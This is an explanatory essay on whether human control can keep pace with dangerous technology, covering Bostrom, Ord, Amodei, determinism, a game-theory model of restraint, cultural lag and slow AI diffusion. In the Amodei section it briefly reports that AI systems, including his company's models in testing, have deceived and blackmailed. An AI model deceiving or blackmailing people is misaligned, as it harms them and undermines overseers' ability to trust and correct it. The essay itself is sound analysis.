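A technology can be a black ball even if it is hard to use, provided each use does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thought that civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same five people could instead make a germ that kills billions. When each attack destroys one city, the damage depends on how many people are willing to attack. He found it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

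The hidden risk is hard to illustrate from history, but a nuclear test in 1954 shows how experts can miss something. American scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, scientists had to calculate whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom remarked that it was lucky the error was in the lithium calculation rather than the atmospheric one.

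The absence of a black ball so far does not rule out the hypothesis. If people had made, say, 10,000 important inventions without drawing one, that record would be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a chance of up to about 3 in 10,000 for each invention. At that rate, the next 10,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one black ball. But a much lower rate would fit the record even better. Inventions are also not random draws, because inventors often have some idea of what they are about to produce. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but said it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His definition has no time limit, so the hypothesis could be true even if the first black ball were a thousand years away.

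### Why better people might not be enough

Joy hoped for more collective wisdom. Bostrom's analysis suggests that it would help much less than one might expect, at least if wisdom means that most people have better motives.

He estimated that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take. Suppose the number required is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, and that 8,000 people are willing. Reducing them to 4,000 saves civilisation only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000. That interval is less than a third of one of the four tenfold ranges, so the chance is about 7.5 per cent.

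Greater altruism would help only a little where millions of people each do slight harm. Bostrom imagined an action that saves a person some fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guessed that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, they would avert disaster only if the saving fell between 1 and 2 per cent.

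Better motives would do the most good among states. A possible first strike would be much less frightening, he wrote, if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Only a handful of governments would have to change their attitude, though he still thought this would be difficult.

### Surveillance, tyranny and protective inventions

Stopping all invention would also avoid the danger, but Bostrom thought this was unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. He therefore proposed two general remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to.

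To show what the policing might involve, he described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send everything to computers. AI software looks for suspicious activity and alerts a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of its economic output.

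Neither remedy prevents every kind of catastrophe. A state that sees everything its citizens do can still launch a first strike, and Bostrom conceded that stronger states have often fought bloodier wars. A world authority might have to force reluctant countries to watch their citizens, because a germ could escape from a single careless country.

The obvious objection is that such a system would help tyrants, and Bostrom accepted this. He wrote that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that political progress might end for good if a bad ideology captured a world government. He claimed only that vulnerability is a reason for these measures, and that the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He did not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them.

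Bostrom answered people who would rather wait until a black ball is in sight before building a surveillance system. A blogger might explain how anyone could misuse a recent laboratory result, he argued, and governments would then have only hours or days to respond, though preparing takes years. He suggested building the system in advance but leaving most of it switched off. He admitted that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" but offered three replies. Designers could require several independent bodies to approve the system's use. A careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. And even if the system raised the risk of tyranny, that risk might be worth accepting.

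This last reply depends heavily on how bad the alternative is. Bostrom set his threshold for devastation well short of extinction because he thought that even people who distrust surveillance would accept it to prevent such disasters. But a civilisation could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, while it might never recover from a worldwide tyranny that watched everyone. His case is therefore strongest for technologies that threaten extinction, because surveillance could do more harm than the lesser disasters it was meant to prevent.

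Other critics point to protective technologies. CIO's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes Kurzweil as predicting that defensive technologies would grow in power along with the dangers. Bostrom agreed that people should try to develop defences before the technologies they protect against, and gave better monitoring of disease outbreaks as an example. He thought even gaining a little time was worthwhile. But he saw no guarantee that a defence exists for every weapon, and thought that attackers might keep the advantage even when technology is as advanced as it can be. Neither he nor Kurzweil could know in advance whether attack or defence would be stronger, because that depends on undiscovered facts about nature.

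In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to things like easily made nuclear weapons, and warned against relying too much on governance. If there is no such trend, governments would be taking on the dangers of strong governance to guard against something that may never come.

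### Ord's estimate

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, argues that humanity is in danger because its power has grown faster than its wisdom. He dates the dangerous period from the first nuclear test in July 1945, when he thinks humanity first became able to destroy itself. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the risk from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each. His estimate for all natural risks combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, was about one in ten thousand.

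Humanity has survived natural risks for about 2,000 centuries, so those risks can hardly be large. There is no such record for AI and engineered germs, and Ord presented his figures for them as his own best judgements, accurate at most to within a factor of about three. Other guesses vary widely. Joy's essay cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who called the chance of survival "better than even" but added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters that Ord's excludes, so they are estimating different things.

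In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI, and did not give a new estimate of the total risk.

The image of a passage to safety assumes that people will learn to bring the risk down and keep it down. If the risk stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16 per cent. His estimate already allows for some of that learning, since he expected people to respond to the dangers as they became clearer.

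### Amodei's essay of 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), by Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs the AI company Anthropic, is the most prominent recent statement of the argument. It starts from a scene in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it.

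The power he means is AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works for days on its own, in millions of copies. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million such geniuses appeared around 2027. The country might have hostile aims. It might obey terrorists, or a dictator who wants to rule the world. Even if it were peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people out of work, or change the world so quickly that societies became unstable.

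The terrorist case fills a gap in Joy's argument. Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough to carry out an attack, but groups like Aum Shinrikyo also lacked practical skill, which an obedient AI genius might supply. Amodei's worry about a dictator is a reason to fear Bostrom's remedies, because the AI that could make total surveillance affordable could also serve whoever controlled it.

Amodei is more hopeful than this list suggests. He says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and he rejects the view that AI will inevitably turn on humanity. He also accepts that AI may not advance as fast as he imagines, though its progress through 2026 has not slowed. In January he wanted limited rules, with stronger ones only if the evidence of danger grew, but later in the year he called for slowing AI development.

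His company sells the technology he describes, so he has an interest in persuading people that it is powerful, and in rules that don't stop him from selling it. Calling the passage "inevitable" also makes it easier to justify building AI. But he also says that AI systems have deceived and blackmailed, and that his own company's models have misbehaved in this way during testing, which is an awkward admission for a seller. His position doesn't show that he is wrong, but it is a good reason to look for independent evidence on how fast AI is improving and how well people can control it.

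### What wisdom means, and whether it is growing

These writers compare power with different things. In Sagan's account, the civilizations that survive are the ones that set limits. Joy wanted humanity to agree on what it wanted and where it was going. Amodei writes about the maturity of institutions, while Bostrom's argument is about policing and world governance and doesn't require people to be wise. A society can have one of these without another. For example, two governments full of thoughtful people may still build weapons they both regret, because neither trusts the other to stop.

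Nobody has measured wisdom in any of these senses for humanity as a whole. Psychologists score individuals on how they reason about difficult situations, including whether they admit the limits of their knowledge and consider other points of view. But we could not infer from a high average score that states could agree to give up a weapon. The argument also risks being circular if wisdom is defined as whatever prevents catastrophe, because then only a catastrophe could show that humanity lacked it, and every year of survival would count as proof that humanity had enough.

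The argument has a strong core that does not depend on exact measurement. If the control that technology requires grows by 5 per cent a year, and the control available grows by 1 per cent, even a society that starts with ten times as much control as it needs will fall behind in about sixty years. A bigger head start only delays this. But the argument holds only if the difference in growth rates persists and more power always requires more control. A vaccine is a counterexample to the second condition, because it adds to human power but reduces the need for control by making a germ less dangerous.

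The best evidence that people have become wiser, at least in their behaviour, is the long decline of some kinds of violence. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker showed that murder rates in western Europe have fallen from tens per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one. He argued that war has declined too, but this is harder to establish because a few very large wars account for most of the deaths. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently distinguish it from chance.

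The fall in murder is evidence against Joy's suggestion that humanity has gained little wisdom in thousands of years. It is much weaker evidence against the argument as a whole, which is about the worst that can happen rather than everyday behaviour. If people become ten times less likely to attack each other, but each attack can do a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage still rises tenfold. A society with very little murder may also still contain the one person in a million who worried Bostrom.

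Cooperation between states has grown as well, but unevenly. Bostrom saw a much faster and more robust trend towards governments being able to watch their own citizens than towards effective global governance. If he is right, societies are gaining control over individuals faster than over the conduct of states, and control over individuals is the kind most useful to a tyrant.

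## The argument that no society can hold technology back

Joy's proposal to give up some research assumes that people can decline a technology they know how to build. Many of his critics, and some people who share his fears, think this is impossible. If they are right, it is useless to advise a society to slow down until its wisdom or institutions catch up.

People defend this view in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some think that technology develops by its own logic and that societies mostly adapt to it, a view scholars call technological determinism. Others blame competition, because rivals who adopt a useful technology will defeat or outspend those who don't. Nick Bostrom has made the more limited claim that if people keep trying, they will eventually gain every important capability that is possible. The differences matter in practice. A treaty might ease competition between two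 countries, for example, but it would do little about a habit of mind that both share.

### Technology with a logic of its own

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler described machines as a new form of life that was developing much faster than animals or plants. He observed that more people every day spent their lives tending machines, and thought it only a matter of time before the machines held "the real supremacy". He recommended destroying all of them immediately, and added that if readers replied that this was impossible, they would only prove that they were already slaves.

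The letter is at least half a joke, and its last step doesn't prove that no society can hold technology back. People in 1863 could not have given up all their machines without terrible hardship, but they might still have refused a particular new one. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler himself imagined a country that had destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made this argument in *The Technological Society* (1954). He wrote about "technique", meaning any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, which includes office procedures and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that once measurement has shown which method works best, nobody really chooses it. For instance, he thought that when a surgical operation becomes possible, people no longer make a decision about it. But a method is efficient only for a particular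 aim. The fastest railway may not be the cheapest or the safest, and somebody has to decide which matters most.

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, took up that problem in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they already have. A space agency that has reached the moon, for example, may look for another mission that needs large rockets. He also described drift, in which each invention has effects nobody intended and people spend their time reacting to them. Neither process requires machines to have a will. Winner thought people had lost control largely by not paying attention. He suggested that they temporarily disconnect some technologies to find out how much they depended on them, so he probably did not believe control was impossible.

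### Competition

Vinge argued that competition would make the singularity impossible to stop. He wrote in 1993 that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less capable than an unrestrained one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

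Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, developed this into a general theory in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door, without making anyone go through it. Dafoe answered in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that military and economic competition "forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group uses it to gain an advantage, the first must eventually adopt it or lose its resources to the second. His main example is Japan, which largely turned away from firearms until American steamships arrived in 1853.

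The theory also explains why people who study the same history disagree about it. Someone who reads the minutes of an engineering meeting finds people making choices based on their ideas and interests, with no separate force called technology, while a scholar who compares societies over a thousand years finds that nearly all of them moved towards more powerful tools. Dafoe compares the second scholar to a person who notices that the tides follow the moon but can't yet say how the moon moves water. A close study of daily life can easily miss the influence of wars, because they are rare in any given year and because rulers who expect one may change their policies before anyone attacks them.

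Competition is stronger at some times than at others. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, describes a study in which countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more widely among states. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, which suggests that the distribution of power affects how fast countries adopt technology. The finding supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also means that the pressure on a society depends partly on political conditions, which can change. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

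The theory applies only to technologies that give their owners an advantage. A country gains little from a germ that would kill its own people along with the enemy's, or from a machine it can't control, so competition gives it no good reason to build either. But a government may still build one because it wrongly thinks it can control it, or because it fears a rival that thinks so.

### Whatever can be invented

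Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices. It would be true of flight even if nobody had built a jet, so long as people had found some good way to fly.

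The argument also doesn't specify when a technology will appear, which makes it hard to test. If people have not yet gained some capability, a defender can always say they will gain it later. The best evidence is indirect and comes from cases in which several people independently invented the same thing. If many people are close to an invention, it will probably appear even if one of them gives up.

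*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including the telephone, photography and the theory of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 261 examples. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

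A list of simultaneous discoveries doesn't show how common they are. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that also count discoveries made only once. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that another researcher would make the same discovery first on about 2.5 per cent of projects. Records of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 give a similar rate of simultaneous discovery, 2.9 per cent. For American patents the rate is only about 0.02 per cent. If there is a 2 or 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will think of an abandoned idea and publish it, then more likely than not nobody will do so in twenty years.

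But important ideas attract more people. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the probability that nobody finds it in twenty years is only 12 per cent. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them he found a plausible parallel effort, even if only a workable description. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. The rate of parallel efforts didn't change much over the period. The legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, goes further, claiming that two or more teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's figures suggest that this is too strong, although he may have missed some failed efforts that left no record.

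This is good evidence that a single conscientious inventor can do little to hold a technology back. If she burns her notes, somebody else will probably reach the same result within a decade or two, if it is an important one. It is much weaker evidence about whether a whole society can hold a technology back. Most of the inventors on these lists were trying to succeed, in countries that rewarded them for it, so their record can't show what would have happened if governments had forbidden the work and other scientists had refused to do it. The lists also contain only things that people invented, so they leave out any possible technology that everyone has overlooked or declined to develop.

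The record also includes some long delays. Ogburn and Thomas counted the laws of heredity as a multiple discovery because three botanists reached them in 1900, but Gregor Mendel had presented them to a local scientific society in 1865. Clancy describes how Soviet and American mathematicians drifted apart during the Cold War. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the American Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

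### The Collingridge dilemma

A society that could refuse or redirect a technology would still need to know when to do it. The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

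Cars are his best-known example. An early British royal commission thought their most serious problem was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. There were few cars and no motorways, so the commission could have recommended almost anything, but it could not foresee traffic jams or smog. By the time later governments knew about both, millions of people lived in suburbs they could reach only by car, and any government that tried to restrict driving had to answer to them.

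Dafoe gives two reasons why choosing early is hard. Someone who wants to steer technology has to identify two paths that would both work, when companies would pay well to know of even one. They then have to predict where each path leads, including the later inventions it will make possible. Dafoe doesn't think these difficulties make the effort pointless. For example, someone could have invented the seat belt before the car and had it ready.

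Collingridge didn't think control was hopeless either. Since people can't foresee the harm, he wanted them to choose technologies that are easy to correct and to keep alternatives available. A town that keeps its trams when cars arrive pays a little more each year, but it can still choose trams over cars later. This advice fails for a technology whose first serious accident can't be undone.

### Two rivals

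An example from game theory shows how competition can lead two countries, A and B, to advance a technology even though they would both prefer mutual restraint. Each chooses whether to restrain the technology or advance it. If both restrain it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one advances it, that country gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both advance it, each gets 1, because neither gains an advantage and both face the danger. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

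| | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A advances | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by advancing and 3 by restraining. If B advances, A gets 1 by advancing and 0 by restraining. So A does better by advancing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both advance and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained. Vinge's prediction about frightened governments follows even if neither country is foolish or wicked.

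Now suppose that the two agree to restrain, and that if A cheats, B detects it with probability q. B then advances too, and both end up with 1. If B doesn't find out, A gets 4. The expected payoff from cheating is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q.

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, and cheating is worth 4 − 3q on average, where q is the chance of being caught. Cheating is therefore worth less than complying whenever q is greater than one third, even if inspectors miss more than half of all cheating. In this example, a ban needs much less reliable enforcement than the almost perfect authority von Neumann thought necessary.

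The result depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose that a country which advances alone gets 13 instead of 4, perhaps because it can then dominate its rival permanently. Inspectors would have to detect cheating more than five times in six, and early enough for B to catch up. But if the technology is so dangerous that even a country which advances alone expects only 2, A has no reason to cheat on a rival who restrains, even without inspectors. Much of the disagreement about whether restraint is possible is about which of these numbers is right.

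More rivals make agreement harder. If each of ten countries independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60 per cent.

### Choice in design

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker disputed the idea that technology has a single path that anyone could hold back. In a 1984 article they studied the bicycle, whose modern form now looks like the obvious result of steady improvement. Many riders in the 1870s used a bicycle with a huge front wheel. Athletic young men admired it because it was fast and risky, while women and older men tended to see it as unsafe, and some makers tried other designs to please them. The low-wheeled bicycle with a chain and air-filled tyres took from 1879 to 1898 to become the standard.

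The makers of the air tyre offered it as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration, so they thought the tyre ridiculous until riders using it began to win races. They then adopted it for speed rather than comfort. Pinch and Bijker concluded that an invention doesn't succeed simply because it works, since people first have to agree on what counts as working.

This is a good reply to Ellul, who took efficiency for granted. It is less effective against Dafoe, because competition converted the sporting cyclists. The study also shows that people had more freedom over the form of the bicycle than over whether there would be bicycles at all. But a technology's form can greatly affect how easy it is to control. A reactor that shuts down when its cooling fails needs less supervision than one that melts down, and a society that can't prevent nuclear power may still be able to insist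 on the safer kind.

### When people believe in inevitability

Fisher and Severini argue that people who think transformative AI is inevitable rely more on a view of history than on technical knowledge. Bostrom made the arrival of a "posthuman" world depend on two conditions, that technological development continues and that superintelligence is feasible. Anyone certain that such a world will arrive has to be sure of both. Kurzweil bases his confidence on exponential curves that run back to the beginning of the universe, but his critic Theodore Modis thinks most such curves flatten out. Modis has himself misjudged where a curve would flatten. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, and in the United States it has since passed 90 per cent.

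Fisher and Severini also cite evidence that research is getting harder, including an estimate that its productivity halves about every thirteen years. AI has progressed rapidly since they wrote, which makes a slowdown in that field look less likely. This doesn't undermine their argument about inevitability, though, because a trend shows what people achieved while they were trying hard to continue it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, held while companies spent enormous sums to keep it going, so it doesn't show what would have happened if they had stopped.

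They also warn that the belief can make itself true, because powerful companies and governments that think someone is bound to build an artificial general intelligence have a strong reason to build it first. The two-rival example supports this. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheating, and A thinks B will restrain with probability p. If A restrains, it gets 3 when B does too, and an average of 0.5 when B cheats, since half the time A finds out and catches up. If A advances, it gets an average of 2.5 when B restrains and 1 when B doesn't. Restraint is then the better choice only if p is more than one half. So with the same payoffs and inspectors, two countries will both hold back if they trust each other but will race if they think a race is unavoidable.

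This doesn't mean people should simply stop believing in races, because a country that holds back in the mistaken belief that its rival will too gets the worst result in the table. Dafoe similarly warns against giving people who want to shape history "a naive model of what's possible". Inspectors could help by providing information about the rival, which theories of history can't supply.

Personal experience can also make a technology seem unavoidable. Dotson (2015), writing about technology and democracy, argues that the constraints people live with shape their beliefs about what is obligatory. Someone who grew up in a suburb without buses may never have thought of the car as a choice. This would explain why so many people find determinism obvious, and it is a reason to give their agreement less weight as evidence.

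### "Eventually" and "now"

The completion conjecture supports the claim that somebody will build a technology eventually, but not the conclusion people often draw from that claim, that they must build it now. Even if the conjecture is true, people may still affect when technologies arrive and in what order, and Bostrom himself wanted defences to arrive before the dangers they protect against.

To justify building now, a person has to show that a rival is close behind, that being first brings a lasting advantage, and that waiting wouldn't make the technology much safer. These claims are about particular rivals and machines, and they can be false even if the technology is inevitable in the long run. A company five years ahead of everyone else can't honestly say that a six-month delay would let a competitor build the invention first.

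Clancy's 10 per cent figure gives some idea of how much time restraint might gain. If an important invention has a 10 per cent chance of appearing each year, the average wait is ten years. Suppose that a ban drives nine tenths of the researchers out of the field and the chance falls in proportion, to 1 per cent. The average wait becomes a hundred years. A tenth of the researchers carry on despite the ban, and the invention is still certain to appear eventually, but several generations have had time to prepare.

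In practice the chance would rise above 1 per cent, because the ingredients of an invention usually get cheaper. Dafoe notes that some of the main ideas behind neural networks, the kind of program used in modern AI, had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once it was cheap enough, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was likely to make the breakthroughs soon. A ban on research therefore gets harder to maintain over time, unless governments can also limit the supply of something the research requires.

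Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, but he wrote that people still had the freedom to "establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push can have a large effect, and admitted that it may not be clear which way to push.

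## The argument that control catches up

People may learn to govern a technology even if nobody can stop it from arriving. Many writers who worry less about the control gap think it opens after an invention and then closes as institutions adjust. Some expect it to stay small, because new technology takes decades to spread or because inventors develop protections as well as dangers. A few doubt that technology is speeding up at all.

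### Cultural lag

The sociologist William Ogburn, who helped compile the 1922 list of simultaneous inventions, also gave the best-known account of how institutions fall behind machines. In *Social Change*, Ogburn (1922) distinguished a society's "material culture", such as its houses, factories and machines, from its "adaptive culture", the laws, customs and beliefs through which people adapt to those things. He thought that material culture usually changes first, and that people live by rules suited to the old conditions until the rest catches up. For example, Americans felled trees freely when forests were plentiful and people were few, and he estimated that they continued for at least 25 years after they should have begun to conserve them. He called this delay a lag, and the idea became known as cultural lag.

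His fullest example is compensation for American workers injured in industrial accidents. When people worked with simple tools, accidents were rare, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been negligent. Machines made accidents common, but judges developed three defences that protected employers. An employer could argue that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's negligence. Some states later weakened these defences, but insurers in New York still paid for only about one reported injury in eight in the first decade of the twentieth century. The states then replaced lawsuits with laws that made payment almost automatic. Five states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 had them by 1921.

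Ogburn thought the country had needed these laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, and he dated the adjustment to about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. To estimate the harm from the delay, he assumed that one in every thousand men in industrial jobs died in an accident each year, which gives about 300,000 deaths from 1870 to 1910. Earlier laws would have supported the families of the men who died. He thought they would also have prevented many of the accidents, since an employer who has to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

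The example is encouraging in that most American states acted within a decade of the first few. But Germany had passed its compensation law in the 1880s, about thirty years before most of them, which suggests that the length of a lag depends on politics as well as technology.

Lags are hard to measure. Ogburn admitted that American industry grew gradually, with no sharp break to show when the old law stopped working. If a new law was needed by 1850, the lag was 65 years, and if it was needed by 1870, the lag was 45. Calling the delay a lag also assumes that the later law was the right adjustment. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne accuses Ogburn of presuming progress in this way and criticizes how he explained and measured change. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the idea as subjective, but many intellectuals kept using it.

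A more serious objection is that the theory gives no way to tell when adjustment will come too late. A society can measure a lag only if it survives until the lag ends. Industrial accidents killed people a few at a time, so legislators could always act the following year. A technology that could kill most people, including legislators, within hours might not leave a society Ogburn's half-century to adjust.

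### Slow diffusion

If a new technology spread slowly enough, even a long lag in controlling it might do little harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that its effects on society will take decades. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they compare it with electricity and the internet.

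Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is turning a method into products. Adoption is a decision by a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the broader spread of its use through society. A laboratory can improve a method in a week, but a hospital still has to test the product, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. They think that most of the benefits and risks of AI come from its use, so faster progress in the laboratory does not necessarily mean faster effects on society.

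One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on diagnoses doctors had already made. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

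### How American factories changed to electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example from the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Electric motors slowly replaced this arrangement. Devine (1983) dates their first use in a factory to about 1884, and David (1990) found that they provided less than 5 per cent of the power for American factory machinery in 1899. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives the later figures.

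| Year | Electricity's share of power for American factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1884 | First use in a factory |
| 1899 | Less than 5 per cent |
| 1919 | Just over 50 per cent |
| 1929 | Nearly 80 per cent |

David and Wright blame the delay partly on the price of electricity, which fell substantially only after about 1914. Owners also had steam-era factories that still worked, and it didn't pay to replace them. Many added motors to the old system, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. The largest gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so builders could make them lighter and on a single storey, with the machines arranged in the order of the work.

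The benefits arrived late, then quickly. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 per cent a year relative to the labour and capital used. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year on the same measure. David and Wright attribute only part of this acceleration to electricity, because the end of mass immigration had also made labour much more expensive, which pushed employers to use it better.

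It therefore took about 35 years for electricity to supply half the power in factories. Such slow diffusion gives institutions a long time to build safeguards, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to build them, and Ogburn's example shows that the time may go unused. American industry also grew gradually, yet the states passed their compensation laws about half a century late.

### How fast people are adopting AI

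Measured by the number of users, AI has spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI (programs that produce content such as text and images) in August 2024, within two years of its mass-market release. Only 20 per cent had a personal computer three years after computers reached the mass market, though trying a chatbot is much cheaper than buying a computer. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. A year later, the economists who ran the survey put the figures at about 55 per cent of adults and 5.7 per cent of working hours.

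On a rough comparison, this is still faster than the electric motor, which had less than 5 per cent of its market fifteen years after it entered the factory. The comparison is weak because the motor's figure is a share of mechanical power and AI's is a share of hours. AI also had the advantage of running on computers and networks that people already owned.

The effects on the economy have been much slower to appear. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the labour market, though he disagrees with them about safety. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In a November talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) called the pattern of adoption so far "totally normal". He argues that early adopters show what is possible,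 while most people wait until a tool is obviously useful.

Critics of the slow-diffusion argument mostly attack what Narayanan and Kapoor infer from it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first making its aims safe. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies. This second criticism is fair, since both sides expect a gradual start and disagree about what follows.

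The hospital example also applies poorly to the AI industry itself. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it is ready, with no sales contract and little retraining. Diffusion is therefore likely to be fastest in the laboratories where an intelligence explosion would begin.

### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of controlling AI focus too much on two extremes. One is to give a system the right values and trust it to act on them. The other is to have a person approve everything it does, which wastes most of the benefit and often leads the person to approve things without checking them. They prefer the methods engineers use for other complicated systems. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it. Its owners can give it access only to what it needs for a task, make its actions reversible, and install automatic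 cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will be this kind of supervision.

For society as a whole, they recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from accidents and attacks, whatever their source. They consider the alternative, nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI), unworkable because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. They also think it would be dangerous, because if everyone relied on a few companies' models, a flaw in one could affect everyone at once.

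Of the four parts of control, they largely give up on limiting who has the technology and rely on preventing accidents and correcting harm. That may be reasonable for chatbots and driverless cars, but it would be a strange policy for nuclear weapons. They exclude military AI from their argument, so it doesn't address much of what worried von Neumann. They also acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared.

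The two men later clarified, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that slow diffusion protects jobs but doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about attacks depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They think restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, so they would rather have governments screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, and help hospitals and schools find the flaws in their software.

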